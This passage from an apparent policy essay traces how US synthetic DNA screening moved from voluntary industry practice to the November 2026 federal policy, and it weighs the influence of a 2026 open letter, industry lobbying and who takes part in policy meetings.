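They also describe the interviewees as biosecurity professionals, who are more likely than most biologists to worry about misuse. It is easy to agree that standards should be clearer, but people disagree about what they need. Academics wanted checks that would not delay an authorised Ebola researcher who orders Ebola material. The FBI wanted tools that give clearer measures of confidence. Some DNA companies did not screen because of the cost and technical difficulty. A useful meeting would have to settle how many false alarms researchers should tolerate and who should pay for checking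 them.

### From talk to rules on synthetic DNA

Companies, scientists and officials have discussed the screening of DNA orders for more than twenty years, so it is a good test of whether dialogue leads to rules. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe how it began. At a conference in Berkeley in May 2006, some participants proposed that companies screen orders and report suspicious ones, but the participants did not vote on this. The next month, *The Guardian* revealed that its reporter had ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London.

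That summer seven companies formed a consortium to coordinate their screening. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a faster and cheaper method that left out human experts, but withdrew it within months, after critics objected that it would miss too much. In November the two manufacturers and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with a common screening protocol. Through discussion, companies had created a lasting voluntary standard in about three and a half years.

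The government was slower. In December 2006 its biosecurity advisory board recommended mandatory common standards and proposed that federally funded scientists buy only from companies that met them. Officials instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010 because it was easier to update and needed no new regulator. The White House did not make screening a condition of research funding until April 2024. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework that set this condition.

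According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised an open letter to Congress that was published on 3 June 2026. The signatories, a group of scientists, executives and former officials, wanted Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory throughout the United States during that session.

FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among its signatories. Eight of the first 69 people on the list worked for companies that make synthetic DNA. Two speakers from the 2025 workshop, James Diggans and Jaime Yassif, also signed, as did David Baker, whose institute had hosted the summit that led to the 2024 protein-design commitments. The signatories acknowledged that the evidence on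 present threats from AI was "genuinely mixed".

The White House issued its new screening policy on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* compares it with the 2024 framework, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the 2024 framework's timetable.

| | 2024 framework | Policy of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
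| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | The same |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides (DNA letters), falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Records | Required | Required for at least eight years |
| Proof that screening works | Mostly suppliers' own assurances | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies screening tools and tests suppliers |
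| Benchtop DNA machines | Controls on sales | Machines must also refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions |
| Penalties | Tied to funding | Loss of funding, for up to five years |

The new policy phases in and takes full effect in October 2027. The main improvements are in verification and enforcement. NTI also points out that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

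The President had ordered the policy thirteen months before the letter, and the recordkeeping and the 50-nucleotide threshold were already in the 2024 framework, so none of these originated with the letter. The signatories most wanted the policy to cover everybody, but the White House did not do this. The letter may have hurried officials who were already late, but there is no public evidence of this.

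The letter's clearest effect was on Senator Jon Ossoff, who quoted it on 24 June when writing to the White House science office about AI and synthetic DNA (Senator Ossoff's office (2026)). A House bill on screening followed on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The letter may have helped the bill along, but senators from both parties had introduced a similar one in January. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 between 2022 and early 2026. Many of the 18 were reports, letters or bills that never passed, but they show that interest was growing well before June. By mid-November NTI was hoping for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, so the signatories will probably miss their deadline.

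Some signatories have since pointed out problems the policy leaves unresolved. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays interviews from *Science* in which Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order many fragments from different suppliers, each too short to be screened, and join them together. Gronvall, who was not a signatory, noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. By one estimate, about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, so the policy does not apply to it.

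Even this partial success depended on conditions that AI drug discovery lacks. The companies sell a physical product, many of them were already screening, and the signatories could make one specific request. A group discussing toxicity models would first have to agree on what developers should do.

### Influence, membership and follow-through

Companies that help to write rules may write them to suit themselves. The founders of the 2006 consortium said openly that they wanted to lobby for what they considered sensible regulation. They complained, among other things, about a 2004 law that made it a serious crime to synthesise smallpox without permission. Congress had defined smallpox so broadly that the ban arguably covered the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine. The government's advisory board agreed with the companies and recommended repeal. In this case, the companies had an interest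 in the change and were also right about the science.

Mehta and Hopkins raise a more lasting worry, that large companies can afford to comply with screening rules more easily than small ones and so may gain from them. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, answers that several screening tools are free. This only partly addresses the worry, because someone still has to investigate the orders that the software flags. Epstein and colleagues report that companies already found this work expensive in 2009. NTI makes a better argument, that careful companies currently have to compete with ones that skip the checks. A rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage, whatever its effect on large firms.

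The AI executives who signed the letter asked for new duties on DNA suppliers, not on themselves. Screening may still be a good idea, and the signatories wrote that the case for it does not depend on any particular view of AI. But their support is weak evidence of whether they would accept similar rules for their own models.

These meetings often have a narrow range of participants. Almost all the speakers at the 2025 workshop came from American institutions, and none came from a large drug company. Spiez is more international, but attendance is by invitation only. A small, invited group can talk more freely about weapons, and the published reports let others learn from the discussion. Still, a company that has never thought about misuse has no reason to read them. Organisers could reach such companies by searching for software that predicts severe toxicity or designs toxins and inviting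 its developers.

The complaint that nothing follows from these meetings is harder to answer, because hardly anyone checks. The Spiez organisers could ask speakers from the past decade whether the conference led them to change their data, methods, safeguards or release plans. They could also ask researchers they considered but did not invite whether they made similar changes. The comparison would be rough, but better evidence than the story of one company.
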